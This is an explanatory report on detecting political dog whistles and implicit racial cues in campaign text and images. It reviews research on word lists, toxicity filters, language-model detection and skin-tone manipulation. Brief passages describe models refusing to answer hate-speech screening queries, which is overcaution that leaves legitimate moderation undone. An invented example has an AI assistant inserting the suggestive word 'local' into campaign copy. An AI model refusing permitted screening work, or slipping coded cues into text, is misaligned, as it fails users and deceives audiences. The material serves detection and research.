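A dog whistle lets a speaker send a message to one group that others in the audience are unlikely to notice. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a 2019 speech in which the US senator Josh Hawley criticised the "cosmopolitan elite". Many listeners would take "cosmopolitan" to mean worldly, but others recognise it as a code word for Jews. The paper adopts an account in which a speaker's words have their ordinary content and also hint at what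 kind of person is speaking. Listeners who catch the hint use it to work out the second meaning. Everyone else gets only the ordinary meaning, and the speaker can claim to have meant only that if challenged. Hawley never said "Jewish", and the speech alone can't show which meaning he intended.

McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles. Ideology and trust*, distinguishes "identifying" dog whistles, which only hint at who is speaking, from "enriching" ones, which also change the message. A line from a hymn may only tell churchgoers that the speaker is one of them. "Cosmopolitan" is enriching if it turns a complaint about elites into a complaint about Jews.

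The political scientist Bethany Albertson tested such a line, "wonder-working power", which George W. Bush used in his 2003 State of the Union address and which comes from the hymn "There Is Power in the Blood". She made videos of an invented candidate for Congress giving a short speech about compassion. The videos differed only in the last sentence, which contained the hymn phrase, openly religious language or nothing religious. She showed them to 402 Pentecostals and to a national sample of 783 people, who rated the candidate from 1 to 5.

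| | Nothing religious | Hymn phrase | Openly religious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentecostals, first impression | 3.47 | 3.94 | 3.73 |
| Pentecostals, likely to vote for him | 3.27 | 3.51 | 3.42 |
| General audience, first impression | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.44 |
| General audience, likely to vote for him | 3.35 | 3.21 | 3.03 |

The coded phrase worked at least as well as open religious language with Pentecostals, and it lost the candidate much less support among the general audience. The effect on Pentecostals' votes was borderline significant, and it was no longer significant when Albertson included Pentecostals who didn't know the phrase, as one would expect of a code.

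Most people who had heard the phrase before could name church or a hymn as its source, so this code doesn't depend on staying unnoticed. The philosopher Jennifer Saul (2018) calls a dog whistle overt if the speaker means the target audience to recognise it, and covert if it works on people without their recognising it. She also allows for unintentional dog whistles, as when someone repeats a phrase without knowing its second meaning. An Oxford University Press blog post (2024) gives the Willie Horton advertisement as a clear example of the covert kind. Religious language may work both overtly and covertly. Science on Religion's *Religion influences political opinions unconsciously* (2011) summarises an earlier study by Albertson in which such language helped politicians even among current and former Christians who said they wanted less of it in politics.

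Ordinary insinuation needs no code, so any listener can work out the accusation when a candidate says, "My opponent was sober at last night's debate." Torices argues in *Understanding dogwhistles politics* that covert dog whistles bring an attitude to the foreground and differ from such implications, including in how a speaker can deny them. If that is right, asking a reader "What does this sentence imply?" is a good way to find an insinuation but may not reveal a covert dog whistle, because it contains no hidden claim to report.

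### Word lists and trained filters

The simplest way to search for coded words is with a list. Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, mostly American, with over 1,000 variant forms. They drew on academic work, news coverage and online wikis, and gave each entry an explanation and a real example. A list is easy to use, and anyone can see why it flagged a sentence.

It also flags many innocent sentences. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) searched Reddit posts and congressional speeches for the glossary's terms and found about 7.1 million matches, but could not yet tell coded uses from ordinary ones. Mendelsohn and colleagues warn that the harmless meaning may be more common for most entries. For example, "bankers" is on the list because some antisemites use it as a code.

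Lists also go out of date. *The utility of (political) dogwhistles* describes a "life cycle" in which the benefits of using a code change along with its deniability. For example, Mendelsohn and colleagues report that the members of Congress who mentioned Willie Horton in 1988 were on average extremely conservative, but soon afterwards the speakers who used his name were more liberal. Many of them were presumably criticising the advertisement, so a list that still contained "Willie Horton" would mostly flag critics.

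Some dog whistles use only ordinary words, so a list of coded terms will miss them. In *Populism as dog whistle politics*, Bonikowski and Zhang argue that plain criticism of elites can now work as one, because politicians have so often combined it with ethnic nationalism. They found no comparable effect for the criticism of economic elites that is common on the radical left.

Filters trained on labelled examples can use the rest of the sentence, but they tend to rely on openly hostile words. Mendelsohn and colleagues filled the gaps in 237 hateful sentence templates with a group's ordinary name, a slur or a dog whistle. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Perspective, a widely used toxicity filter from Google. Perspective rated the sentences with dog whistles as much less toxic, although the rest of each sentence was just as hateful.

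More specialised training helps. Wei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Cracking the Code*, describe six ways of coding hate speech: irony, metaphor, puns, abbreviations, idioms and argot (a group's own slang). They used language models in two ways to separate implicit hate from neutral sentences. They asked the model directly, and they trained a small classifier on the model's internal representations of thousands of labelled sentences.

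Both methods were scored by F1, which combines the share of true cases caught with the share of flags that are right, and equals 1 for a perfect result. On two English datasets, the top trained classifiers scored 0.70 and 0.73, while the best direct answers scored 0.43 and 0.33. Adding descriptions of the six types raised the best classifier scores by 0.04 to 0.08. That gain is probably slightly overstated, because it comes from comparing the best of dozens of combinations with a handful of baselines.

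### Asking a model for the hidden meaning

A reviewer can also ask a language model what a phrase might mean, then check the answer. In 2023 Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the hidden meanings of the terms in their glossary. GPT-3's answers were right 8.5 percent of the time when the question contained neither a definition of dog whistles nor the word "secretly", and 54.3 percent of the time when it contained both. A model asked only to proofread a leaflet may therefore not flag a coded term that it could explain if asked.

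Kruk and colleagues used a harder test of 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. Given a few worked examples, Google's Gemini was right 87 percent of the time about whether a sentence contained one, compared with 67 percent for 62 online workers. When the task also included defining the dog whistle, Gemini's accuracy fell to 74 percent and the workers' to 47 percent, even though the workers only had to pick a definition from a list.

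The researchers then gave GPT-4 the coded meaning of a term and asked which of ten sentences used it that way. They repeated the question and kept only consistent answers, which raised the share of correct flags to 96 percent but caused more true cases to be missed. They used this method to build a much larger collection, and 85 percent of the 400 examples checked by hand were correct.

de Kock, Riabi and colleagues (2025), in *IYKYK*, studied the private vocabulary of two online forums, the white supremacist site Stormfront and a misogynistic forum for "incels", men who call themselves involuntarily celibate. Experts had labelled 3,050 words from each. Of seven openly available models, Llama 3.3 was best at recognising which words belonged to the forum's in-group language.

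On the incel forum, Llama 3.3's correct definitions rose from 45 to 90 percent when it was given ten example posts showing how people used each word. Examples can also mislead. "Apache" can be a transphobic joke, but all ten posts supplied for it were about real helicopters.

The most recent test uses restaurant reviews. Some Chinese speakers hide complaints in friendly-looking reviews by writing words that sound like the ones they mean. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected 7,744 reviews, 900 of them coded, and asked five models to find the coded ones. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 had F1 scores of 0.74, 0.77 and 0.78.

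| Test | Task | Model | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendelsohn and colleagues | Give a listed term's hidden meaning | GPT-3 | 54% correct |
| Kruk and colleagues | Say whether a sentence contains a dog whistle | Gemini | 87% correct |
| Kruk and colleagues | Define the dog whistle | Gemini | 74% correct |
| Wei and colleagues | Separate implicit hate from neutral text | Classifiers built on Llama 2 | F1 of 0.70 and 0.73 (English), 0.81 (Chinese) |
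| de Kock and colleagues | Recognise a forum's in-group words | Llama 3.3 | F1 of 0.80 (incels), 0.64 (Stormfront) |
| de Kock and colleagues | Define those words from ten posts | Llama 3.3 | 90% correct (incels), 74% (Stormfront) |
| Wan and colleagues | Find coded restaurant reviews | DeepSeek-V3.2 | F1 of 0.78 |

The scores come from different tasks and can't be ranked against each other. Newer models very likely do better than GPT-3, GPT-4, the 2024 version of Gemini and Llama 2 did. The poor direct answers in Wei and colleagues' experiments probably reflect the limits of Llama 2 more than the limits of asking a model directly. The results for Llama 3.3 and the 2026 review test are closer to current practice, but they too come from small or older systems. A better model would detect more coded words and use context better, but it couldn't recover context missing from the text.

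Models also sometimes refuse to answer. Gemini's software blocked some of Kruk and colleagues' requests, especially those containing words such as "terrorists", and Llama 3.3 occasionally declined to define a term because it was hateful. A screening system has to record a refusal as a missing answer, or the most offensive text could pass as clean.

### Why innocent words are hard

"Inner city" can be a plain description, as it probably is in a transport leaflet that promises more buses for the inner city. In 2014 the US congressman Paul Ryan spoke of a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", with generations of men not working. Mendelsohn and colleagues observe that some listeners would hear a stereotype of Black men as lazy. Since the same term appears in both cases, a reviewer has to judge how the sentence portrays the people who live there.

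People can use a word innocently even in its coded sense. Most of the false alarms that Kruk and colleagues examined in their collection came from people who were discussing a code or had used it without meaning to discriminate. In 2001, for instance, Representative Cynthia McKinney used the word "terrorist" while warning that Muslims abroad feared a war against Islam. She referred to the association between Muslims and terrorism to criticise it. A campaign that quotes its opponent's dog whistle to condemn it would be wrongly flagged in the same way.

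People keep inventing codes. Kruk and colleagues found Reddit users using "terrorists" to mean liberals who supported gay and transgender rights, a meaning missing from the glossary. Users of the incel forum regularly build new words from parts such as "-cel" and "-maxx", so software can often detect a new one even when its meaning is unknown. Software can't detect a political code this way when the code is an ordinary English word.

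Some screens flag text just because it mentions a group. Wei and colleagues found that giving a model more information about coded language sometimes made it flag neutral sentences about sensitive groups. But the right label can be uncertain, as in their example of a tweet asking about Haiti, Liberia and other countries where Black people never faced redlining, the American practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. The dataset labels the tweet harmless, but it can easily be read as insinuating that discrimination doesn't explain Black poverty, and on that reading the model was right to flag it.

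Screens can also treat groups unequally. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When to Invoke*, describe a check that changes only the group named in a sentence. In their example, a model rates the same hostile statement 0.88 when it names Black people, 0.69 for white people and 0.82 for immigrants. To correct this, they tell the model to judge the sentence without regard to the group and to keep its scores within 0.02 of each other.

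That instruction will make the scores more equal whether or not the model's judgment has improved. It also suits open hostility better than implicit cues. "They always know where the money is" repeats an old stereotype if "they" are Jews, but not if they are Norwegians. A screen that had to give both versions the same score would miss that difference.

### From hate speech to campaign copy

Coded words are easier to identify in hate-speech benchmarks than in campaign copy because the surrounding text often reveals what a coded word means. A reader unsure about an odd word on Stormfront can read many other posts by people who share the site's ideology. A leaflet about housing may contain one suggestive adjective among two hundred polite words, and its author has good reason to keep the rest innocuous.

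The research includes some political speech. Half of the sentences in Kruk and colleagues' 100-sentence test were of the formal kind found in Congress. When Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 to list dog whistles, it produced 69 percent of the formal ones in their glossary but only 13 percent of the informal, mostly online ones. They suggest that the model may have memorised articles that expose particular phrases. If so, a model would do well on "law and order", which journalists have discussed for decades, and worse on a phrase that a campaign adopted last month.

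Davidson and Wu (2015), in *Measuring Implicit Racial Priming with Automated Text Analysis*, worked with real advertisements from American elections in 2000 and 2008. They cite earlier research which found that recognisable code words rarely appear in political advertising, so matching the text against a word list would detect little. Training a classifier would also be difficult, because people would first have to agree on which advertisements contained an implicit appeal.

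Davidson and Wu used a topic model, software that groups words that tend to occur together into themes, to compare advertisements that showed members of minorities with those that didn't. Advertisements that showed them were more likely to discuss education and children's health insurance, and less likely to discuss taxes. Davidson and Wu suggest that many of these advertisements were meant to look inclusive. The method can show which themes accompany which pictures, but a person still has to decide whether a pairing is hostile or friendly.

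None of these tests measures how well a system finds implicit cues in a polite leaflet. A high score on forum posts is a reason to try the system on campaign copy, but it doesn't show how many cues the system would catch there.

### Most flags can be wrong

Even a good screen will produce mostly false alarms if the cues are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 advertisements contain an implicit cue, and that a screen has 80 percent sensitivity (it flags 80 percent of the advertisements with a cue) and 95 percent specificity (it passes 95 percent of those without one). The screen will flag 80 advertisements with a cue and 495 without one.

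| | With a cue | Without a cue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 flags are right, or about one in seven. The screen is still useful, because a reviewer can find 80 of the 100 cues by reading 575 advertisements instead of 10,000. But a regulator or newspaper that published the 575 as a list of manipulative advertisements would falsely accuse 495 of them. Specificity would have to be 99.2 percent for half of the flags to be right at the same sensitivity.

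A second screen of the flagged advertisements would help if its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first. With the same error rates, it would keep 64 of the true cases and about 25 of the false ones, so 72 percent of the remaining flags would be right. In practice, two language models trained on similar text are likely to wrongly flag the same innocent phrases, which would make the gain smaller.

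A benchmark can contain far more coded reviews than a model would meet in everyday use. About 12 percent of the restaurant reviews in Wan and colleagues' test were coded, and 77 percent of DeepSeek-V3.2's flags were right. Judging by its scores, the model wrongly flagged about 3 percent of the uncoded reviews. But when the researchers read 5,391 Chinese-language restaurant reviews that they had not preselected for codes, they found only 19 coded ones, or 0.35 percent. At that rate, if the model caught the same share of coded reviews and wrongly flagged the same share of uncoded ones, only about 8 percent of its flags would be right. The real figure might be somewhat higher, because the test included uncoded reviews that the researchers had picked out for looking suspicious.

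Nobody has a comparable count for implicit cues in campaign advertisements, so the 1 percent in the example is an assumption. If the true share were 10 percent, 64 percent of the flags from the same screen would be correct.

### Comparing drafts

A flagged sentence still needs a careful reading, and an earlier draft makes this much easier. The reviewer can then ask what a particular change added, which is a narrower question than whether the whole text is prejudiced. The procedure has five steps:

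1. Recover the earlier drafts, from the document's version history, tracked changes or the log of the AI assistant. An outsider may have to make do with an older leaflet or a version sent to other voters.
2. Mark every word that someone added, removed or replaced, however dull it looks.
3. Show each version to different readers, so that nobody goes looking for the difference. Ask what the candidate is promising and whether the sentence suggests anything that it doesn't say. Put the same questions to several language models, more than once and in separate sessions.
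4. Replace the suspect word with a neutral synonym that keeps the literal meaning, and ask new readers.
5. Record every answer, including refusals and minority views, along with who gave it.

Take an invented pair of sentences. A staffer wrote the first, and an AI assistant suggested the second:

- Earlier draft: "Lee Marsh will reserve new apartments for families who have waited longest."
- Published version: "Lee Marsh will keep new apartments for local families who have waited longest."

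The assistant made two changes, replacing "reserve" with "keep" and adding "local". Both could matter, since "keep" might suggest that someone is trying to take the apartments away. The reviewer therefore tests them separately, and also tries "families who live in the county" as a neutral substitute for "local families". With ten readers for each version, the invented results are as follows:

| Wording | Readers who thought it suggested that outsiders were getting the apartments |
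|---|---|
| "reserve … for families" | 1 of 10 |
| "keep … for families" | 1 of 10 |
| "keep … for local families" | 6 of 10 |
| "keep … for families who live in the county" | 2 of 10 |

"Keep" seems harmless. "Local" seems to suggest more than its literal meaning. Six of ten readers noticed a suggestion about outsiders in the version with "local", but only two of ten did when the sentence stated the same restriction in plainer words. Of the six, four thought the outsiders were immigrants and two thought they were people from the next county. Ten readers per version are too few to be sure, since chance could fairly easily produce that gap. But the reviewer now knows which word to test on a larger audience, and the campaign can use the plainer wording without losing anything.

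The record should also include the case against this reading. The housing programme may by law serve only county residents, in which case "local" is accurate. The answers also don't show why the assistant chose the word or whether it would change anyone's vote.

A majority vote is a poor way to settle the readers' disagreement, since a dog whistle can be expected to divide them. If the four readers who thought of immigrants were all immigrants themselves, or all older homeowners, that would be more informative than the total. Kruk and colleagues reasonably kept only consistent answers because they wanted a collection of clear examples, but a reviewer who did the same would discard some of the best evidence of a divided audience.

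Comparing drafts can't reveal a cue that was there from the start. If the staffer's first draft had already said "local families", there would be no change to mark. The reviewer can still use the fourth step, replacing each phrase that describes a group of people with a plainer one and checking whether the implied claim disappears.

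## Examining pictures and video for small meaningful changes

Reviewers can compare versions of a picture, as they can with text, if they can find an earlier version. Pictures have no equivalent of swapping in a synonym, so the reviewer has to measure what changed and then work out what the change suggests. Researchers have studied changes in the apparent darkness of a candidate's skin far more than any other kind.

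### Skin tone in the advertisements of 2008

Messing, Plaut and Jabon (2017), in *Bias in the Flesh*, examined 126 video advertisements that the Obama and McCain campaigns released between July and November 2008. They took 534 still images from them, 259 of Barack Obama and 275 of John McCain. An analyst drew an outline around the candidate's face in each still, and software read the red, green and blue values of every pixel inside it. The researchers defined a pixel's brightness, V, as the highest of the three:

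V = max(R, G, B)

V runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. Averaged over the face, it was 0.62 for McCain and 0.51 for Obama.

The researchers then compared the brightness of the stills with the content of the advertisements. They counted a still of Obama as dark if it was in the darkest quarter of the McCain campaign's pictures of him. Of the advertisements that linked him to crime, for instance through the former radical William Ayers, 86 percent contained a dark still, compared with 30 percent of the others. The darkest stills also got darker as election day approached, although the stills did not get darker on average.

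The difference between 86 and 30 percent is large, but it rests on few advertisements. The reported test result fits six of seven crime-linked advertisements and 12 of 40 others. An advertisement with more stills is also more likely to include a dark one by chance, and the comparison doesn't adjust for this. If a quarter of all stills are dark, an advertisement with seven randomly chosen stills has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.75⁷). When the researchers used each advertisement's average brightness instead, the difference was no longer significant. They argue that one washed-out picture doesn't cancel the effect of a dark one, which is reasonable, but the finding depends on that choice of measure.

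The measurements also can't show whether anyone altered a picture. A still with a V of 0.40 could be a darkened copy of a brighter photograph or an unaltered copy of a dark one. After several news outlets accused the McCain campaign of deliberately darkening Obama's skin, Messing and Plaut replied in Good Authority that they didn't know the campaign's intentions. It might have darkened the pictures to make the advertisements more ominous, as campaigns do with opponents of any race. Or it might have picked dark photographs from the many available, perhaps without thinking about skin. The Obama campaign's own pictures of him were darker on average than the McCain campaign's, so a low V is not suspicious by itself.

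A reviewer needs the source photographs to tell whether a picture was altered or just selected. Weaver (2010), in *The Electoral Consequences of Skin Color*, describes a case from the same year in which the originals were available. A Republican advertisement in a Minnesota congressional race showed the Democrat Ashwin Madia, the son of Indian immigrants, in distorted stills that made him look several shades darker than he did in the original images. To show biased selection, the reviewer would need the whole set of photographs that the campaign could have used, which is harder to get.

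### What a darker picture brought to mind

Messing and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 630 online participants saw a photograph of Obama, either lightened (V = 0.72) or darkened (V = 0.53) from the original (V = 0.68). Participants then filled in the missing letters of eleven words, such as L A _ _, which could become "lazy", "lake" or "land". The main measure counted three words with clearly negative associations: "lazy", "dirty" and "poor".

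In the original analysis, people who saw the darker version gave 36 percent more of these answers. Messing explains in *Replication of 'Bias in the Flesh'* that this figure was wrong because the software he used to check participants' locations had failed to place many Americans in the United States, so he had left them out. The corrected manuscript excludes 26 people for their location, down from 266. With the others restored, the increase fell to 20 percent. Messing had also chosen the three words partly because answers to them went together. When he applied that rule to the corrected data, "black" replaced "dirty" and the increase fell to 8 percent.

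He then repeated the experiment with 3,151 people, some of whom saw slightly different images. In the table, "light" and "dark" give the average number of stereotype-related words per person. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the pictures had no effect.

| Data | Words counted | Light | Dark | Increase | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Lazy, dirty, poor | 0.33 | 0.45 | 36% | 0.008 |
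| Original, corrected | Lazy, dirty, poor | 0.33 | 0.41 | 20% | 0.038 |
| Original, corrected | Lazy, black, poor | 0.79 | 0.86 | 8% | 0.203 |
| Replication | Lazy, dirty, poor | 0.36 | 0.37 | 3% | 0.611 |
| Replication | All eleven | 1.30 | 1.37 | 5% | 0.040 |

(The corrected manuscript gives a p-value of 0.069 for the 20 percent increase, presumably because it includes a slightly different set of people.)

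The best estimate is therefore about 5 percent, or one extra stereotype-related word for every 14 people. Even this is uncertain, because Messing did not preregister the replication and the other combinations of words he tried gave p-values between 0.057 and 0.611. He argues correctly that counting all eleven words is more reliable because errors in individual words tend to average out, but it was still one of several possible measures.

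Of the eleven words, only "Black" showed a significant difference, while "lazy", "dirty" and "poor" showed little difference. The darker picture may have made people think of race without making them think of anything bad. If so, it would still be an implicit cue, but a weaker one than "stereotype activation" implies.

Messing also combined the original and new data to look at opinions of Obama. The darker picture lowered conservatives' feelings towards him by about 4 points on a 100-point scale and made almost no difference among everyone else. The gap between the two groups was significant (p = 0.039), but similar gaps in ratings of his competence and trustworthiness fell just short of significance. Messing chose this comparison after a critic had questioned the original analysis, so it is exploratory and would need to be confirmed by a new experiment.

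Messing tried the same manipulation on Jesse White, a less well-known Black politician. Only 36 percent of people who saw the light version said he was Black, compared with 83 percent of those who saw the dark one, so Messing could not separate the effect of a darker shade from the effect of seeing a Black candidate. Reviewers therefore have reason to take such edits more seriously in local races. Most voters already know a president's race, but they may have only a leaflet to go on for a city council candidate.

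A third study by Messing and colleagues used a national survey from autumn 2008. People glimpsed a photograph of Obama and then rated an unrelated Chinese character as pleasant or unpleasant, on the theory that their feelings about the photograph would affect the rating. They rated characters as unpleasant more often after darker photographs. Adjusting for colour saturation cut the estimated effect by almost half, to about 3 percentage points between the lightest and darkest photographs. The analysis used 61,032 ratings but only eight photographs, which also differed in expression and lighting, so it is weak evidence about skin tone.

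### From associations to votes

In 1993, Nayda Terkildsen published the earliest experiment on skin tone and voting. She gave people from jury pools in Louisville, Kentucky, a newspaper story about an invented candidate for governor. The photograph showed him as white, as a light-skinned Black man or as a dark-skinned Black man. According to Weaver's summary, the 348 white voters were less willing to vote for either Black candidate than for the white one. Once Terkildsen accounted for self-monitoring, meaning how much people adjust their behaviour to social norms, they were also less willing to vote for the darker man than for the lighter one.

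Mendelberg points out that, in the same results, racial attitudes predicted support most strongly when the candidate was light-skinned, except among people who cared little about social norms. Their attitudes mattered more when he was dark-skinned. She concludes that a dark face, unlike a light one, put norm-conscious voters on their guard. If she is right, the shade that lowers average support most may not be the one that primes racial attitudes most, so a reviewer should measure lightening as well as darkening.

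In January 2008, Iyengar, Messing and colleagues showed 3,714 Democrats and independents pictures of Obama, Hillary Clinton and John Edwards, along with each candidate's position on four issues (*Do Explicit Racial Cues Influence Candidate Preference?*, 2010). Support for Obama was 4.6 points higher with the lightened picture of him than with the darkened one. The researchers call skin colour "explicit" because anyone can see it, but a darkened photograph is an implicit cue in Mendelberg's sense.

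People responded to the unaltered photograph much as they did to the dark version, even though its brightness of 0.68 was much closer to the light version's 0.72 than to the dark version's 0.53. If darkness itself reduced votes, darkening the photograph by 0.15 should have had a larger effect than lightening it by 0.04. Perhaps voters react once a face passes some brightness threshold, or perhaps the lightened picture was flattering for another reason. Chance could also have distorted the result for one of the three groups.

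Iyengar and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,100 people in late October. The differences between the pictures were only 1 or 2 points and not significant. The researchers think voters knew Obama well by then and no longer relied on his appearance. That is plausible, but the October experiment was too small to rule out the January effect. With four equal groups, the margin of error on the difference between any two would be about 8 points.

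The average also combined shifts in opposite directions, as in the invented priming example where two voters' changes cancelled out. Participants took a reaction-time test of how readily they associated Black faces with negative words. For people two standard deviations above average on this test, the predicted chance of voting for Obama was 18 percentage points higher with the light picture than with the dark one. For people two standard deviations below average, it was lower by a similar amount. These are a model's predictions for the extremes of the scale, where few people score. Racial resentment made no significant difference to how people responded to the pictures.

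The newest evidence makes the direction of the effect less predictable. Earlier researchers often blended different faces, which changes facial features as well as skin tone. For *The Caucasian Persuasion*, Yadon (2026) had a designer change only the skin tone in one photograph of an invented Black candidate for Philadelphia's city council, then showed the resulting campaign websites to white Americans.

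| Year and candidate | Effect of darker skin on willingness to vote for the candidate |
|---|---|
| 2019, man | 5 points lower (p < 0.10) |
| 2023, man | No difference |
| 2023, woman | About 4 points higher (p < 0.05) |

In 2019 the penalty was concentrated among people who said that being white was important to their identity (14 points) and among Republicans (15 points). By 2023 the penalty had disappeared, and white voters preferred the darker-skinned woman to the lighter-skinned one. Yadon suggests that news coverage of Black women as the backbone of the Democratic Party and more liberal racial attitudes among white Democrats may have contributed to the change, but these explanations are guesses about a difference between two surveys. Her main analysis covers only people who correctly identified the candidate as African American, which avoids the problem with the Jesse White pictures.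 The results hold when she includes everyone.

These experiments are consistent with a single exposure to a darker picture having anywhere from no effect to an effect of about 5 points on support for a little-known Black man. They don't show that darkening always hurts, so measuring skin tone can identify a picture worth testing but can't establish that the picture does harm.

### Faces, expressions and neighbouring words

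A campaign can also change whom a candidate resembles. Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), in *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*, used software to make candidates' faces subtly resemble those of individual voters. They did this with over 1,000 voters in three studies of separate elections over three years. They concluded that people base their votes partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections.

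Iyengar and colleagues note that blending a face with another tends to make it more attractive, as well as adding a resemblance. In their October experiment, they blended Obama's face with others, and to keep the comparison fair, they also blended McCain's with a stranger's. The Obama blends were 70 parts Obama to 30 parts a face with typically African or European features, and the researchers found no significant effect on opinions of him. So changing a face's features does not reliably change voters' opinions, although neither of the faces added to Obama's was the voter's own.

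An outsider would find it hard to discover that a sender had blended a different voter's face into each copy of a portrait, because any single copy looks ordinary. A reviewer would have to collect copies from several recipients and compare the eyes, nose and jaw. If these features differ between copies, the sender has personalised the face.

An altered expression, such as the tears in the White House photograph, is easier to describe, but its effect is hard to isolate. In the 2008 advertisements, stills of a smiling Obama were slightly brighter than the rest (0.57 against 0.53, p = 0.07). A campaign that picks an unsmiling photograph may therefore also get a darker one, and viewers could be responding to the expression or the brightness. An experiment on expression would have to keep the face's brightness constant.

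The effect of a face can also depend on the accompanying words, as in Valentino, Hutchings and White's Bush advertisement. The words and the face don't have to appear at the same time. Mendelberg describes an experiment in which 100 white students read newspaper stories about either violent crimes or something else, none of which mentioned anyone's race, and then judged a defendant in a different case. Reading about violence made them more likely to blame the crime on the defendant's character, and so to find him guilty, if a photograph showed that he was Black, but not if he was white.

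In video, a cue can come from the order of the shots. Suppose an advertisement shows a smashed shop window for three seconds and then cuts to an opponent greeting supporters, most of them Black. Each shot may be genuine and unedited. A reviewer who checked the frames one at a time would miss the cue, so reviewers have to record what came just before each face and what the narrator was saying.

### Changes too faint to notice

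The closest thing to an invisible cue is the adversarial perturbation, which comes from research on machine vision. It is a faint pattern of pixel changes that leads an image-recognition system to mistake one thing for another, such as an elephant for a clock. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) tested whether such patterns also affect people.

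In three of their experiments, each with about 390 participants, people viewed two nearly identical versions of a photograph for as long as they liked and chose, for example, which looked more like a cat. The researchers had altered one version so that a machine would classify it as more cat-like. The maximum change to any colour value ranged from 2 to 16 steps on a scale of 255. People chose the altered version about 53 to 57 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. The effect grew with the size of the change.

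The most telling experiment compared two versions of a picture, one with a pattern of added noise and the other with the same pattern flipped from left to right. Both had the same amount of noise, so the result is hard to explain by one version looking more damaged.

This is good evidence that a change can sway a choice while seeming like meaningless noise. However, the researchers forced people to choose between two versions when the photograph itself gave them little to go on. They point out that in ordinary viewing, a picture's main content dominates people's responses so strongly that the faint signal has no visible effect. The experiments also dealt with cats, trucks and bottles rather than judgments of politicians. An earlier paper, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people agreed only weakly with machines on adversarial images, and that this agreement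 fell nearly to chance after controls for details such as the choice of images and answers. The 2023 experiments partly answer that objection, but a campaign that wanted to influence voters would have little reason to prefer this method to an ordinary unflattering photograph.

Software can also miss things that people can see. In *Hate in Plain Sight*, Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested moderation classifiers and general-purpose vision models on AI-made scenes with hidden hateful words or symbols. The best classifier flagged at most 24.5 percent of the scenes, and the best general-purpose model at most 10.2 percent. Blurring the pictures and then adjusting their contrast raised the share that OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged from 3 to 70 percent. The general-purpose models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2, are now several generations old, so current ones may do much better without these adjustments.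 The percentages also don't measure false alarms on harmless pictures, which the same adjustments could increase.

### How to inspect a picture

These studies suggest a procedure that a newsroom or election monitor could follow with ordinary image software.

1. **Find the original.** Look for the photographer's version, the agency copy or the full video, and note where each file came from. Don't rely on memory. In the experiments described in the University of Chicago's *Political views may skew perception of skin tone, new study finds*, students thought that lighter photographs of Obama were more representative of him if they shared his politics. Two honest reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a picture looks "too dark".
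2. **Align the versions.** Scale and crop them until fixed points such as the corners of the eyes, a collar and the edge of a door coincide. Stretching shows up at this stage. If the whole frame is wider, then a round logo will have become an oval, but if only the face is wider, the logo will still be round.
3. **Measure the same regions in both.** Outline the face, neck, hands, clothing and background, and record the average brightness of each. Include something that was about as bright as the face in the original.
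4. **Look for one explanation that covers every region.** A change of exposure, a filter or poor printing affects the whole picture, while retouching affects part of it. An edit detector or a provenance record may help to locate the altered part.
5. **Look at the picture small, blurred and with its contrast adjusted.** This can reveal a large pattern that the details obscure.
6. **List the changes before interpreting them.** Then ask about each one separately. What does it suggest about the person, and does it suggest the same thing without the caption?
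7. **Check the sender's other pictures.** A campaign that darkens everything has a house style. One that lightens its own candidate and darkens the opponent has some explaining to do.

Small differences in brightness are very common, so an automatic search through thousands of pictures would mostly flag harmless ones, just as text screens mostly flag harmless text when cues are rare. It is better to choose the pictures and the comparison before measuring anything.

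If the published picture is identical to the original, the reviewer can still examine how it was selected. Suppose an agency offers 40 photographs from a debate, and an attack leaflet uses the darkest. A random choice would do this 1 time in 40. If the campaign picks from the darkest quarter in each of six leaflets, the chance is about 1 in 4,000 (0.25⁶). Luck would then be an unlikely explanation, but the pattern wouldn't show that the campaign chose the photographs for skin tone. The candidate may also look tired or angry in the darkest photographs, so the reviewer should compare expressions too.

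### One darker face, three explanations

In an invented example, a photograph shows a candidate in a white shirt at a wooden podium in front of a pale wall. An opponent prints the photograph on a leaflet beside the words "Soft on crime", with the candidate's face clearly darker than in the original. The table shows average brightness in the original and in three possible versions of the leaflet.

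| Region | Original | Whole picture evenly darkened | Middle tones darkened | Face alone darkened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Podium | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Wall | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Shirt | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Face divided by wall | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A reviewer who measured only the brightness of the face, as Messing and colleagues did, would get 0.48 for all three versions. Dividing the face's brightness by the wall's helps, because the ratio stays at 0.80 when someone darkens the whole picture evenly but drops to 0.64 when they darken only the face.

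But the ratio can also mislead. Many programs have a control that darkens the middle tones more than the bright ones, and here it lowers the ratio to 0.73 even though nobody singled out the face. The podium shows whether the face was treated separately, because both started at the same brightness. In both versions where the change applied to the whole picture, the podium darkened exactly as much as the face. In the last version the podium stayed at 0.60, so someone or something treated the face differently.

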